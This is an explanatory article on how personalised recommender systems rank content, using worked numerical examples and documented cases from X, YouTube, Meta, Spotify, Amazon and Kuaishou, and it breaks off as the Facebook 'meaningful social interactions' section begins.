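# Personalised recommender systems: how they weigh engagement, user preferences and diversity, and how to measure and limit the harm

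## What recommender systems do and whose interests they serve

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos, songs, products, job openings or ads, for a particular person. In most cases the person has not asked for any of them by name. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes recommendation from search on this basis, since search needs a query and adapts much less to the individual. The distinction is loose in practice, and *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) counts search engines as recommender systems. The results page of an online shop, where the order depends on what earlier shoppers clicked and bought, raises most of the same questions as a social media feed. On YouTube, recommendations lead to more viewing than searches or channel subscriptions do, according to a 2021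 YouTube blog post by Cristos Goodrow, an engineer who had worked on the system for over a decade.

A recommender agent is a recommender system that acts over many steps, either by adapting to a person over time or by searching and choosing on that person's behalf. By this definition, an ordinary video feed is an agent once it adjusts to a viewer over weeks. Recent technical papers use the term more narrowly. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026) defines an agentic recommender system as one with at least one component built on a large language model (the kind of model behind chatbots) that can plan and act using tools and memory. Suppose someone asks an assistant for a tent for a wet week in Scotland, under £200. The agent searches several shops, drops the tents whose reviewers complain of leaks, asks how many people will sleep in it, and stores the answer for next year. *The Future is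 Agentic* (2025) emphasises that the agent evaluates its intermediate results and revises its plan until it meets the goal or has nothing useful left to try.

### One visit to a feed

Suppose Ana opens a social media app. The platform has already removed posts that break its rules. Candidate retrieval, the first stage of recommendation, narrows the remaining items from as many as billions to hundreds or thousands. This stage has to use little compute, so it relies on rough cues such as the accounts Ana follows and the posts that people with similar habits liked.

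A slower ranking model then estimates how likely Ana is to watch, like, reply to or share each remaining item. Suppose it predicts a 30% chance that she watches a stranger's baking video to the end and a 1% chance that she replies to it. For her cousin's holiday video, the chances are 10% and 8%. A value formula combines these predictions into one score for each video, and the higher score ranks first. If a reply counts the same as a completed view, the baking video ranks first, by 0.31 to 0.18. If a reply counts ten times as much, the cousin's video ranks first, by 0.90 to 0.40. People at the company choose the relative weight of a reply, which Ana's behaviour does not determine.

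The last step before display adjusts the order for reasons the scores don't cover, such as avoiding three videos in a row from one account. This step also adds ads, which a separate recommender system often picks. Ana watches the baking video twice, scrolls past her cousin's post and closes the app at her stop. The app logs all of this, and engineers use her log, along with everyone else's, to retrain the models. The log contains her reactions to the forty posts that reached her screen, but nothing about the thousands that did not.

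### The terms of the argument

Engagement means recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time. Retention is whether a person comes back. If 1,000 people open an app on Monday and 600 of them open it again on Tuesday, next-day retention is 60%. Engagement can be high while retention is low, since someone may spend an hour on a feed tonight and then not want to return.

A revealed preference is what a person seems to want, judged by their behaviour, and a stated preference is what they say they want when asked. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia considered evidence of both. It ruled that the FTC, the US competition and consumer-protection agency, had failed to prove that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, held a monopoly. Users had told Meta in surveys that they wanted more posts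 from friends, but when Facebook raised the amount of friends' content by 20% in some users' feeds and cut it by 20% in others', time on the app barely changed. The judge took this as a sign that users do not much want the extra posts. The experiment showed only that modest changes in the number of friends' posts barely affect how long people spend on the app.

That experiment was an A/B test, in which a company gives randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a service and compares the results. Meta ran another when it introduced Reels, its short videos from strangers, and withheld them from a control group on Instagram. Users with Reels spent almost 50% more time in the app, opened it over 10% more often and were about 5% less likely to stop using it. This is strong evidence that Reels caused the extra time, but time spent doesn't measure whether people were glad to have spent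 it.

Researchers often report the size of an effect in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people differ. If daily use of an app has an SD of 20 minutes and a new feed raises the average by two minutes, the effect is 0.1 SD. If the same feed moves people's warmth towards a political party by 2.5 points, on a scale where the SD is 25, that effect is also 0.1 SD. Readers can therefore compare the sizes of the two effects, but not how much each one matters.

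Many studies compare a personalised feed with a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. This baseline is convenient because it needs no predictive model, but it isn't neutral. A news outlet that posts forty times a day will fill the screen of someone whose friends post once a week, and Moehring and colleagues object that such feeds reward spam-like behaviour.

### What each party wants from the same list

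In *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025) complain that research has judged recommender systems almost entirely by how well they serve the person who receives the recommendations. They list many other interested parties, including the company that runs the system, the providers of the items, and people less directly involved, such as a songwriter who earns royalties when somebody else's recording plays, or children whose teacher picks books from a recommended list. For most purposes, it is enough to consider five parties: the user, the platform, the advertiser, the creator or seller, and society at large.

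On a social media feed, users want posts worth their time, creators want an audience, and advertisers want the attention of likely buyers at a low price. The platform sells that attention, so it wants people to stay and to return; Meta's advertising revenue reached $161 billion in 2024. Ads make the feed worse for users, but only modestly. Facebook keeps a small group of users free of ads, and they spend 7% more time on the platform, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Fewer than 0.01% of users took up the paid ad-free versions that Meta has to offer in Europe. Meta charges advertisers less for ads that suit the person who sees them, which partly aligns advertisers' interests with users', but it also shows more ads to the users it expects to tolerate them.

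A music service funded by subscriptions has less reason to lengthen each session and more reason to keep its customers. Listeners want songs they enjoy, including some new ones, artists want plays, and the service has to pay for the music. In an explanation of its recommendations updated in March 2026, Spotify says it puts listener satisfaction first, but acknowledges that the cost of content, or whether the company can make money from it, may influence what it recommends. Discovery Mode is one way this can happen. An artist or label marks a song as a priority, which raises its chance of appearing in personalised sessions, and Spotify takes a 30% commission on the recording royalties from those streams. The label then needs about 43% more streams in those sessions to break even (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43), unless new listeners also play the song elsewhere.

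*Dance to my Tune!* (Sandrini, 2025), an economic analysis, argues that the platform's power over the mix of songs leads it to promote the cheapest content available, which leaves listeners with a worse selection. Spotify's defence is that it recommends only songs the listener is very likely to enjoy. The paper's argument concerns incentives, and how much actual Spotify listeners lose remains an open question.

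The conflict is easier to see in a shop, because the items have prices. For *Sponsored is the New Organic*, Dash, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) ran 4,800 automated searches on Amazon's sites in the United States, India, Germany and France. In 85% of cases, at least one ad appeared above the top "organic" result, the product that Amazon's own relevance ranking put first. Almost half of the ads were for products that were not in the first three pages of organic results. In more than half of the comparisons, the top ads cost 50% more than the top organic results. In a search for baby wipes, the first four ads averaged $25.80, compared with $18.83 for the first four organic results.

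The researchers used private browser windows and held location and account constant, so they measured the results a new shopper sees, which may differ from a regular customer's. They grant that ads can help a new seller who has no sales history to rank on. But they worry that ads at the top attract clicks, which improve a product's organic ranking, so a seller who pays for position may eventually appear to have earned it. In August 2026 the FTC and 22 states also sued Amazon over hidden surcharges it allegedly charged advertisers in its ad auctions. Amazon called the allegation "patently false", as Anderson (2026) reported in *Federal Trade Commission and 22 states sue Amazon over inflated advertising prices*.

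Society's interest is the easiest to leave out because society as a whole is not a user of these services. It includes the interests of people affected by recommendations they never see. If a jobs site shows engineering jobs mainly to men, the women who miss them have no way of noticing. For this reason, Burke and colleagues count the agencies that enforce equal treatment in hiring among the parties with a stake in the system. The primer *Recommender Systems* (2023) gives the example of a feed that reinforces certain political opinions in an unbalanced way.

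### From star ratings to strangers' videos

Early recommender systems worked mainly from stated preferences. MovieLens, a website that researchers at the University of Minnesota set up in 1997, asked people to rate films and used the ratings to suggest others. In 2009 Netflix paid $1 million to a team whose program predicted customers' star ratings just over 10% more accurately than the company's own. Netflix had given contestants about 100 million ratings of 17,770 films by some 480,000 customers.

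Services with more items, whose users seldom rated anything, turned to behaviour. In 2008 YouTube listed the most popular videos. Its engineers then used clicks, but by 2011 they had found that people often clicked only because a thumbnail had misled them. A tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights, for example, kept landing on videos of people in their bedrooms talking about the match. In 2012 the company switched to watch time, and views immediately fell by 20%. YouTube argued that year that longer viewing was a sign of happier viewers, and mentioned that it also created more chances to earn revenue. Writing later for YouTube, Goodrow was more guarded about linking viewing time to happiness, since people also stay up late watching things they regret. YouTube therefore added surveys, likes, dislikes and shares. Other platforms now also predict many behaviours at once. According to Moehring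 and colleagues, TikTok predicts likes, comments and views in order to increase two overall measures, retention and time spent.

Meanwhile, the pool of posts that recommender systems choose from changed. Facebook and Instagram once showed mainly posts from friends and followed accounts. TikTok, which reached the United States in 2018, chose videos for its main feed by predicted interest, regardless of who had posted them, and Meta copied the format with Reels. By January 2025, Americans spent only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time on friends' content. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia attributed the change partly to better prediction and partly to friends posting less in public and sending more private messages. Whatever the cause, the model now does nearly all of the selecting, from millions of strangers' videos, whereas users did much of it through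 their choice of friends when a feed drew on two hundred of them.

### Plentiful behaviour, scarce judgments

Recommender systems have far more data on what people do than on what they value, which is harder to record. According to Goodrow, YouTube's system takes in over 80 billion signals a day, about 800 times the number of ratings in the whole Netflix contest. YouTube also asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time they spent watching as "valued" only if they give it four or five. Because most viewing is never rated, engineers train a model to predict how other viewers would have answered, and check it against real answers kept out of the training data.

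Collecting more behavioural data does not fix the shortage, because the same act can mean opposite things. People comment on posts they love and on posts that make them furious. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that engagement rises as a post nears the limit of what Facebook allows, even when people say afterwards that they dislike it. Moehring and colleagues quote the passage and blame the design of the feed for this pattern. Goodrow reported no sign of the pattern in the average YouTube video, and said that demoting salacious and tabloid material had raised watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months. Each man was describing his own company's data, so engagement is probably a less reliable guide to what people like on some services than on others, and each service has to check.

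Surveying users does not fully solve the problem either. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted that results from Meta's regular surveys of how users feel about its apps improved when Zuckerberg announced that he would give away much of his wealth. Giving away his wealth does not change what users see in their feeds. News about a company affects answers about a particular video less than answers about the company, but a question about a video still captures a person's view at only one moment. Moehring and colleagues propose that platforms aim for "long-term user value", meaning outcomes that fit a person's considered, forward-looking preferences, which no log records directly.

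The builders of a recommender system start by predicting how users will behave, because every later choice depends on those predictions. They then decide how much each predicted behaviour counts in the value formula, how much weight to give ads, and how varied the list should be. They can compare the resulting ranking with what users say they want and, where the two differ, use users' own judgments to correct it. Harm needs separate tests, because a list can please people today and still change what they want, increase their dislike of political opponents or keep a fifteen-year-old awake until three in the morning. The law limits what a platform may do at each stage, and the limits vary from place to place. Conversational assistants need the same checks because they now make recommendations too, often while answering a question about something else.

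## Predicting what a person will do from past behaviour

The 30% chance that Ana watches a stranger's baking video to the end comes from a preference model. This is a program that learns from recorded reactions how likely a given person is to respond to a given item. The main difficulty is that almost every combination of person and item is missing from the record. In the Netflix contest, the ratings covered only 1.2% of the possible pairs of customer and film. A video feed's log covers far less, because most of the videos are new and nobody can watch more than a tiny share of them.

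### Tastes as lists of numbers

Matrix factorisation, which the leading Netflix contestants relied on, gives every user and every item a short list of numbers, called an embedding. To predict a response, the model multiplies each number in the user's list by the number in the same position in the item's list, then adds up the results. Real systems use dozens or hundreds of numbers per list, but two are enough to show the method.

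Suppose Ana's list is (1.0, 0.5) and the baking video's is (0.9, 0.5). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 1.0 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.15. Most people don't finish most videos, so the model adds a baseline of −2, giving a score of −0.85. The logistic function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−score), turns any score into a probability, here 30%. If her cousin's holiday video has the list (−0.4, 0.4), the same calculation gives −0.2 before the baseline, a score of −2.2 and a probability of 10%.

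Training starts from random numbers and adjusts them after each recorded reaction, so the first number can come to stand for baking without an engineer deciding that it should. Ana finished the baking video, so the true outcome was 1 and the prediction of 0.30 was too low by 0.70. The training program multiplies this error by a step size of 0.1 to get 0.07. It then adds 0.07 times the video's list to Ana's, and 0.07 times Ana's list to the video's. Her list becomes (1.063, 0.535), the video's becomes (0.970, 0.535), and the prediction for the pair rises to 34%. Predictions also rise for Ana with every similar video, and for this video with every user whose list is like Ana's, so one person's behaviour informs predictions about people who have never seen the video.

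The next stage multiplies these probabilities by weights, so they must be accurate as well as in the right order. Engineers check them against reactions they kept out of training. Of 1,000 videos to which the model gave a 30% chance of completion, viewers should finish about 300. If they finish only 200, the model's estimates are 50% too high, and videos that people tend to finish will displace videos that people tend to reply to.

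### Two towers and a transformer

A list learned separately for each video is useless for a video uploaded a minute ago. Two-tower retrieval therefore replaces the stored lists with two neural networks. The user tower turns what the service knows about a person, such as recent activity, into an embedding, and the item tower turns a post's features, such as its author or topic, into another. The model combines the two embeddings only in a final multiplication, so the service can compute the embeddings of all its posts in advance and compute only the user's when the app opens.

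Keeping the towers apart saves a lot of computation. A demonstration set published by the social network X (formerly Twitter) contains 537,000 sports posts from a six-hour window. With 128 numbers per post, comparing one user with all of them takes about 69 million multiplications, which an ordinary laptop can do in a fraction of a second. For bigger collections, engineers use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which checks only the groups of posts whose embeddings lie close to the user's and so misses a few good ones. The drawback of separate towers is that a single list of numbers has to represent all of Ana's interests, so a minor one, such as the tents she looks at every spring, is easily lost.

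The ranking model has only hundreds or thousands of posts to score, so it can compare each one with the details of a person's history. Many recent rankers do this with a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. In a step called attention, the transformer computes how relevant each past event is to a candidate post, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and combines the events in those proportions. Suppose Ana recently finished a video about bread, skipped a football clip and replied to her cousin. The weights for these events might be 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 when the model scores a new sourdough video, and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 when it scores a new photo from the cousin. The model learns from the log how to set these weights. It can also take account of the order of events, so five tent reviews this evening can count for more than five last spring.

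### How X builds its For You feed

X's For You feed is the best-documented large example, because the company has published much of its code. X published code for an older system in 2023 and first released code for the current one on January 20, 2026. Elon Musk, who controls X, had promised an update every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *xs algorithm source code drops* (2026). Bessi (2026) points out in *xAI* that outsiders could read the January version but could not run the code until an update on May 15.

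X's documentation for the May release (X, 2026) describes two main sources of posts. Thunder holds recent posts from all users in memory and, in under a millisecond, returns those from accounts the person follows. It needs no preference model, since the person has already chosen the accounts. Phoenix, a two-tower system, searches for posts from accounts the person doesn't follow. The software then drops duplicates, old posts, posts the person has already seen, and posts with blocked authors or muted words. A second part of Phoenix, the ranking transformer, scores the remaining posts from both sources.

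*A Like Is Worth 0.5* (2026), one developer's AI-assisted reading of a later version of the code, traces a request from a few thousand candidates to the 50 kept after scoring and the 35 shown on screen. The system keeps 15 extra because the checks for spam, violence and similar content run after ranking and remove some of the top-ranked candidates.

The ranking transformer's design comes from Grok-1, a language model from Musk's company xAI, but its inputs are codes for posts, authors and actions instead of words. According to *Phoenix*, the model's documentation, a small public version takes in up to 127 past events and scores up to 64 candidates at a time. Each event consists of a post, its author, what the person did and the part of the app where it happened.

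X has too many posts to store a separate embedding for each. The small model keeps tables of a million rows each for users, posts and authors, and uses two formulas, called hash functions, to assign each post to two rows of the post table. Two given posts have a one-in-a-million chance of sharing a row under one formula and a one-in-a-trillion chance of doing so under both, so the pair of rows identifies a post almost uniquely even though thousands of posts may share each row. The tables take up 1.4 GB, compared with 3 MB for the transformer.

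The transformer scores each candidate post using the person's history but not the other candidates, so a post gets the same score whatever else is in the pool. This lets X reuse scores. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the service stores up to 750 scored posts for three minutes, and someone who refreshes within that time usually gets a feed drawn from the same pool. But ten near-identical posts about one goal can all score highly, so X has to deal with repetition in a later step.

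For every candidate post, the model outputs a separate probability for each of many actions. X's May documentation lists 15, including a like, a reply, a repost, a click on the author's profile, a block and a report. The small model has 19, and by the developer's reading the August code has about 60, some of which are amounts, such as the seconds a person will spend on a post. Separate predictions are more useful than a single "relevance" score because a post can be likely to get both a reply and a block. They also let X set the weight of each action separately, in the value formula. In October 2026 Musk said the company was developing models that better predict viewing time and completed reading (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time*, 2026).

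X also says that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" from the system, along with most hand-written rules. An earlier version had hundreds of such features, according to *x just open sourced its algorithm* (2026). This is a fair description of the ranking transformer, but not of the whole feed. For example, the August code still multiplies the score of a stranger's post by 0.75 and adds a bonus to some posts by people who follow each other.

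### What X's code leaves out

The January release contained no trained model, and heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* noted that X had not disclosed which interactions it had trained on or from what period. In May X added a small trained model, frozen at one point in time. The model X uses on its service is larger and trains continuously. The two sets of documentation give different sizes for the small model, one listing 128 numbers per embedding and four transformer layers, the other 256 numbers and two layers. The 1.4 GB of tables fits the first description if each number takes the usual four bytes.

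X filled several gaps on August 13. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reports that the company published the code for training and running Phoenix, along with the actual weights for combining the predictions. It supplied synthetic data for experiments outside the company. Outsiders can therefore study how the model learns, but not what it has learned from X's users, which matters more for understanding which posts it favours. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* argues that preferences once visible in the source code, such as special treatment of Musk's posts, can now sit inside the trained model, where no reader of the code would find them. Some settings also remain private. Mick, a user who follows each release, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the public code released in early December lacked the last switch for a new penalty on posts that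 fish for replies.

The release is useful because it shows how the stages fit together and what the model predicts. Outsiders mostly have to infer this for other large feeds. But researchers still have to test the live service to learn how the feed treats a particular kind of post.

### Recommenders that generate the next item

Phoenix chooses among posts that an earlier stage has found. Generative recommenders, which several large companies introduced in 2025 and 2026, skip that stage. Engineers first give every item a short code, built so that similar items share their first symbols. They then train a transformer to predict the code of the next item a person will respond to, one symbol at a time, much as a chatbot produces a sentence. Three symbols from a set of 1,000 are enough to identify a billion items. The first symbol might narrow the choice to cooking, the second to bread, and the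 third to a single video. The program extends several partial codes at once and completes the most probable ones.

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, deployed such a system and described it in *OneRec Technical Report* (2025). OneRec handled a quarter of the requests on the company's main app and on a lighter version of it. In A/B tests it raised time spent by 0.54% on the main app and 1.24% on the lighter one. For someone who spends an hour a day on the app, 1.24% is about 45 seconds. Such small gains are normal on a service that engineers have been tuning for years, and they are worth a lot to a company with hundreds of millions of users. More strikingly, OneRec's operating costs were 10.6% of those of the older multi-stage system. Most of the computing still went into processing people's histories, and *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a redesign that reduced total computing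 by another 94%.

After the initial training, Kuaishou's engineers refine OneRec with reinforcement learning. A separate reward model scores the videos OneRec selects, and further training makes OneRec more likely to select high-scoring ones. This builds the company's aims into the model itself rather than into a formula that someone can read and change. Such a system is therefore harder to inspect than X's, where the formula's weights are listed in a file.

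### How the log misleads the model

A more powerful model trained on a misleading log will reproduce the log's errors more closely. The most basic error is selection bias. People can respond only to what the system showed them, and it showed them what it expected them to like, so the log makes items look more popular than they would be if everyone were shown them. People's own choices have the same effect. For *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2007), Marlin, Zemel and colleagues asked users of Yahoo's music service to rate ten songs picked at random. The users rated these songs much lower than songs they had chosen themselves.

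The usual correction is inverse-propensity weighting, which counts each recorded reaction in inverse proportion to the chance that it would enter the log at all. Suppose a service has 500 users who bake and 500 who don't, and it shows a bread video to 80% of the bakers and 10% of the others. Half of the bakers who see it finish it, and so do a tenth of the others:

| Group | Saw the video | Finished it | Weight (1 ÷ chance of seeing it) | Weighted completions |
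|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 bakers | 400 | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |
| 500 others | 50 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| All 1,000 | 450 | 205 | | 300 |

The raw completion rate is 205 out of 450, or 46%. The weighted rate is 300 out of 1,000, or 30%, the same rate the service would have found by showing the video to everybody.

This method can make an estimate depend on very few people. In the second row of the table, five people determine the estimate for half of the users, and if a sixth had finished the video, the overall figure would have risen by one percentage point. If the video had only a 0.1% chance of being shown, each reaction would count a thousand times. Engineers therefore often cap the weights. A cap of 5 in this example halves the influence of those five people, but it also lowers the estimate to 27.5%, which is too low. Another option, doubly robust estimation, starts from a model's prediction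 for everyone and uses the weighted reactions only to correct the model's errors. Neither option helps if the system never showed the video to anyone outside the first group, because there are then no reactions from those users to weight.

Position bias also inflates the figures for whatever the system placed at the top. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues secretly swapped Google's first two results for some student volunteers, who still clicked the one in first place more often. A common correction treats a click as two steps, in which the person first looks at the item and then decides to click. Suppose everyone looks at the first place and a quarter of people look at the fifth. An item with a 10% click rate in first place appeals to 10% of those who look at it. An item with a 4% click rate in fifth place appeals to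 16% of those who look at it (0.04 ÷ 0.25), so it is the better item despite its lower click rate.

To find out how many people look at each position in a list, a service can swap items at random in a small share of visits. Without such swaps, it is hard to tell how much of the first item's success comes from its position rather than its quality, because a working ranker puts good items first. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes another method, used on YouTube. Google's engineers trained a small side network to capture the effect of position, then switched off its position input when ranking videos for users. This raised YouTube's engagement measure by 0.24%, whereas adding position as an input to the main model had lowered it slightly.

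Popularity bias builds up over time because popular items keep gathering data, while a system may drop equally good items after a few unlucky trials. Suppose 10% of listeners would like each of two songs. One has already had 10,000 plays, and the system tries the other on ten people. There is a 35% chance (0.9 to the power of 10) that none of the ten likes it, in which case a system that relies only on the raw like rate never recommends it again. The simplest remedy is to start every song with some imaginary plays, liked at the average rate. With 20 such plays at 10%, the unlucky song has an estimated like rate of 2 out of 30, or 6.7%, so the system may still recommend it.

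Two-tower models can also learn to underrate popular items. To show a model what a person would not choose, engineers often use items that other people in the same batch of data chose. Popular items appear most often among these negative examples, so the model learns to score them too low. *Sampling-Bias-Corrected Neural Modeling for Large Corpus Item Recommendations* (Yi, Yang and colleagues, 2019) corrects for this by subtracting the logarithm of an item's frequency from its score during training. An engineer who penalises popular items because a system seems to favour them, without checking how it was trained, may be correcting for popularity twice.

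The main problem with new users is missing data, rather than distorted data. When a history with room for 127 events contains only three, the model relies mostly on what most people like, so it overestimates how much someone with unusual tastes will like popular items. Services usually ask newcomers to pick some topics or accounts, and use clues such as language and country until there is behaviour to learn from. X's code contains a setting that nearly removes strangers' posts from a new user's feed by multiplying their scores by 0.00001, but it is off by default.

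### Exploration and what it costs

All these corrections need data that a system wouldn't collect if it always showed the items with the highest predictions. Exploration means showing some items in order to learn about them. In its simplest form, the system fills a small share of slots at random and records each item's chance of appearing, which inverse-propensity weighting requires.

The loss from showing random videos is easy to estimate. Suppose a feed shows a million videos a day and people finish 30% of them. If 1% of the videos are instead chosen at random, and people finish 10% of those, the service loses 2,000 of its 300,000 completed views, or 0.7%. The users who get the random videos bear that loss, while the benefit goes to later users and to creators who would otherwise have had no audience.

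Better methods explore where the uncertainty is greatest. Thompson sampling draws a plausible success rate for each item, given the evidence so far, and shows the item with the highest draw. A post with no likes from ten viewers could turn out to be good, so it is sometimes shown ahead of a post with 30 likes from 300. After a hundred viewers and no likes, it almost never is. Other methods also use what is known about the person. In *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) tested one on records from Yahoo's front page and got 12.5% more clicks than with a standard method that ignored differences between readers. They could run the test on old records only because Yahoo had shown some visitors randomly chosen articles.

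X limits exploration to a part of the feed well below the posts people see first. In the August code, at most one post per page of 35 can move up to around fifteenth or sixteenth place, and it must have fewer than 1,000 views and come from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers. The code includes a version of Thompson sampling for choosing the post, but X had it switched off by default. By early December, according to Mick, the scheme covered accounts with up to 50,000 followers but showed their posts only to people who read the language they were written in.

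The low placement protects users from bad guesses, but it also weakens the evidence, because only people who scroll that far see the post, and they probably differ from those who leave after five posts. A new author's poor figures from sixteenth place therefore need the same correction for position as everyone else's before anyone concludes that the post was dull.

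## Combining predictions and business aims into one score

To turn a post's predicted probabilities into one score, the value formula multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight 1 × probability 1) + (weight 2 × probability 2) + …

*Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) quotes leaked TikTok documents that describe such a formula with four terms, for a like, a comment, a play and the expected playing time.

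Suppose Ana's app has to rank an argument about parking in her town (post A) and a guide to mending a bicycle (post B). The model predicts whether she will like or reply to each one, and whether she would say in a survey that it was worth her time. A like has a weight of 1, a reply 15 and the survey answer 1. Post C is an advertisement for a tent.

| Post | Like | Reply | "Worth my time" | Score from likes and replies | Score with survey answer | Score with revenue |
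|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: parking argument | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| B: bicycle guide | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| C: tent advertisement | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

On likes and replies alone, the parking argument scores 0.65 and the bicycle guide 0.27. Nearly all of the argument's score comes from the 4% chance that Ana replies. Adding the survey prediction puts the guide ahead by 0.97 to 0.95, but raising the weight of a reply from 15 to 16 is enough to put the argument ahead again, by 0.99 to 0.98.

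### What an advertisement costs the user

The tent advertisement has a user score of 0.40. If the company expects to earn three cents by showing it and adds 0.20 to the score for each cent, the revenue term is 0.60 and the total is 1.00, which puts the advertisement first. By the company's own estimate, the item in the top slot is now worth 0.40 to Ana instead of 0.97.

The difference of 0.57 slightly overstates her loss, because the other posts only move down a place. If she looks at two posts before her stop, she sees the advertisement and the bicycle guide (1.37 in total) instead of the guide and the parking argument (1.92), so she loses 0.55. If the company counted a cent as 0.18, the advertisement would score 0.94 and come third. The company can't determine by experiment what a cent should count for, because that depends on how much of its users' time it is willing to sell.

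The three cents come from an auction that runs while the app loads. Advertisers bid for a result such as a click, and the platform multiplies each bid by the predicted chance of that result. A watchmaker that bids $3 a click, with a 1% chance of a click, is in effect offering 3 cents for the slot. The tent shop bids only $1, but its chance is 4%, so it offers 4 cents and wins. *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2007) analyses a rule many search engines have used, in which the winner pays just enough to keep its place. The tent shop would pay 75 cents a click (3 cents ÷ 0.04), so the platform expects to earn 3 cents from showing its ad.

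Platforms usually adjust the offers for quality as well. Meta's guidance for advertisers describes a "total value" made up of the bid, the estimated action rate and the quality of the ad, which Meta judges partly by how often people hide it. If people often hid the tent ad and the platform took 1.5 cents off its offer, the offer would fall to 2.5 cents and the watchmaker would win with 3 cents. Advertisers whose ads annoy people therefore have to bid more to win, but the company decides how large the penalty is.

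Some platforms keep advertisements out of the value formula. The 2025 version of X's code inserted them at fixed positions, according to Bekavac and Mayer (2026) in *A Code-Level Audit of X*. The August 2026 version adds them after ranking. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, it also sorts ordinary posts by whether they are safe for a brand to appear beside, and can then move them so that each ad has suitable posts around it. Advertising can therefore change the order of ordinary posts without being part of their scores.

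### How companies choose the weights

Employees usually set the weights by hand. Milli and colleagues write that these employees rely on A/B tests, user surveys and their own judgment. The researchers propose a more systematic approach, based on how well each behaviour separates posts people value from posts they don't, and how accurately the model can predict that behaviour. In the simplest version, a behaviour's best weight for a user is proportional to the first quantity divided by the variance of the prediction error.

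Suppose Ana is 10 percentage points more likely to like a post she values than one she doesn't, and the error in predicting likes has a variance of 0.01. Dividing the gap by the variance gives 10. For the survey answer, the gap is 40 points, but so few people answer surveys that the variance is 0.08, and the result is only 5. The like should then get twice the weight of the survey answer, even though it is a weaker sign of what she values. Applied to data on about 70 million web links shared on Facebook, the method produced weights that delivered more value to users than weights that ignored prediction error. They also reduced misinformation, although the method was not designed to do so.

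Creators complicate the choice of weights because they respond to them. In the paper's model, this doesn't harm users, because two rival producers work equally hard to provoke the rewarded behaviour and their efforts cancel out. But this result depends on the assumption that each item's true value is fixed, and the Facebook case below suggests that this is often false.

An A/B test shows how proposed weights affect clicks, revenue, retention and survey answers, but staff must still decide how much of one to give up for another. A common solution is to pick one measure to raise and set limits on the rest. For example, a team might launch a new weight if it raises replies by 1% and lowers next-day retention by no more than 0.2 percentage points.

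Such a limit works only if the test can detect a breach. With 10,000 people in each group and retention of 60%, chance alone can produce a difference of about 1.4 percentage points, so the test would probably miss a real loss of half a point. With a million people in each group, the difference due to chance shrinks to about 0.14 points.

The team also has to choose measures that rise when the service gets better and fall when it gets worse. In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2012), Kohavi, Deng and colleagues describe a bug that gave some users of Microsoft's search engine, Bing, very poor results. Searches per person rose by more than 10% and revenue per person by more than 30%, because people had to search again and clicked more ads. A team that used those two measures to judge its weights could choose weights that make the service worse.

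### Why a two-week test can favour the wrong change

Even a good measure can mislead when people take months to react. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Huang, Reiley and Riabov, 2018) reports an experiment on almost 35 million listeners to Pandora, an American internet radio service that plays advertisements between songs. Pandora divided the listeners at random into nine groups and kept them in those groups for 21 months. The group with the most advertising heard more than twice as many ads as the group with the least. Listeners who heard more ads listened for fewer hours, on fewer days, and were more likely to have stopped altogether by the final month. The effect on listening was three times as large as a one-month experiment would have found.

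A difference of that size can reverse a decision. Suppose a service plays 5% more ads an hour and listening falls by 2% in the first month. It then sells 2.9% more advertising (1.05 × 0.98 = 1.029), so the change looks profitable and would pass a two-week test. If the fall in listening later grows to 6%, the service sells 1.3% less advertising than before the change (1.05 × 0.94 = 0.987) and has a smaller audience.

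Google found a similar delay in search. *Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) showed that people who see poor ads gradually learn to ignore ads in general. Google used the results to predict long-term effects from short tests, and halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages.

A holdout group, which a company exempts from changes for a long period, can also reveal losses too small for any single test to detect. Suppose a platform makes twenty changes in a year and each lowers retention by 0.1 points. Each change could pass its own test, even with a million people in each group. Together they would lower retention from 60% to 58%, and the loss would be obvious in a comparison with a holdout group that had received none of the changes. Moehring and colleagues want platforms to keep such groups for at least 12 months and publish the results. They also observe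 that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage, which gives those teams little reason to look for a loss that appears next year.

### Facebook's points for "meaningful" interaction

Facebook's 2018 change of formula is the best-documented case of weights that went wrong, because a former employee, Frances Haugen, disclosed a large collection of internal documents. In late 2017, commenting, liking and resharing had been falling. That December, Metz reported for CNN Business, the company planned a new measure for its News Feed called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. When Zuckerberg announced the change in January 2018, he said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook, but that the time would be more valuable, since research had linked passive viewing to lower well-being.

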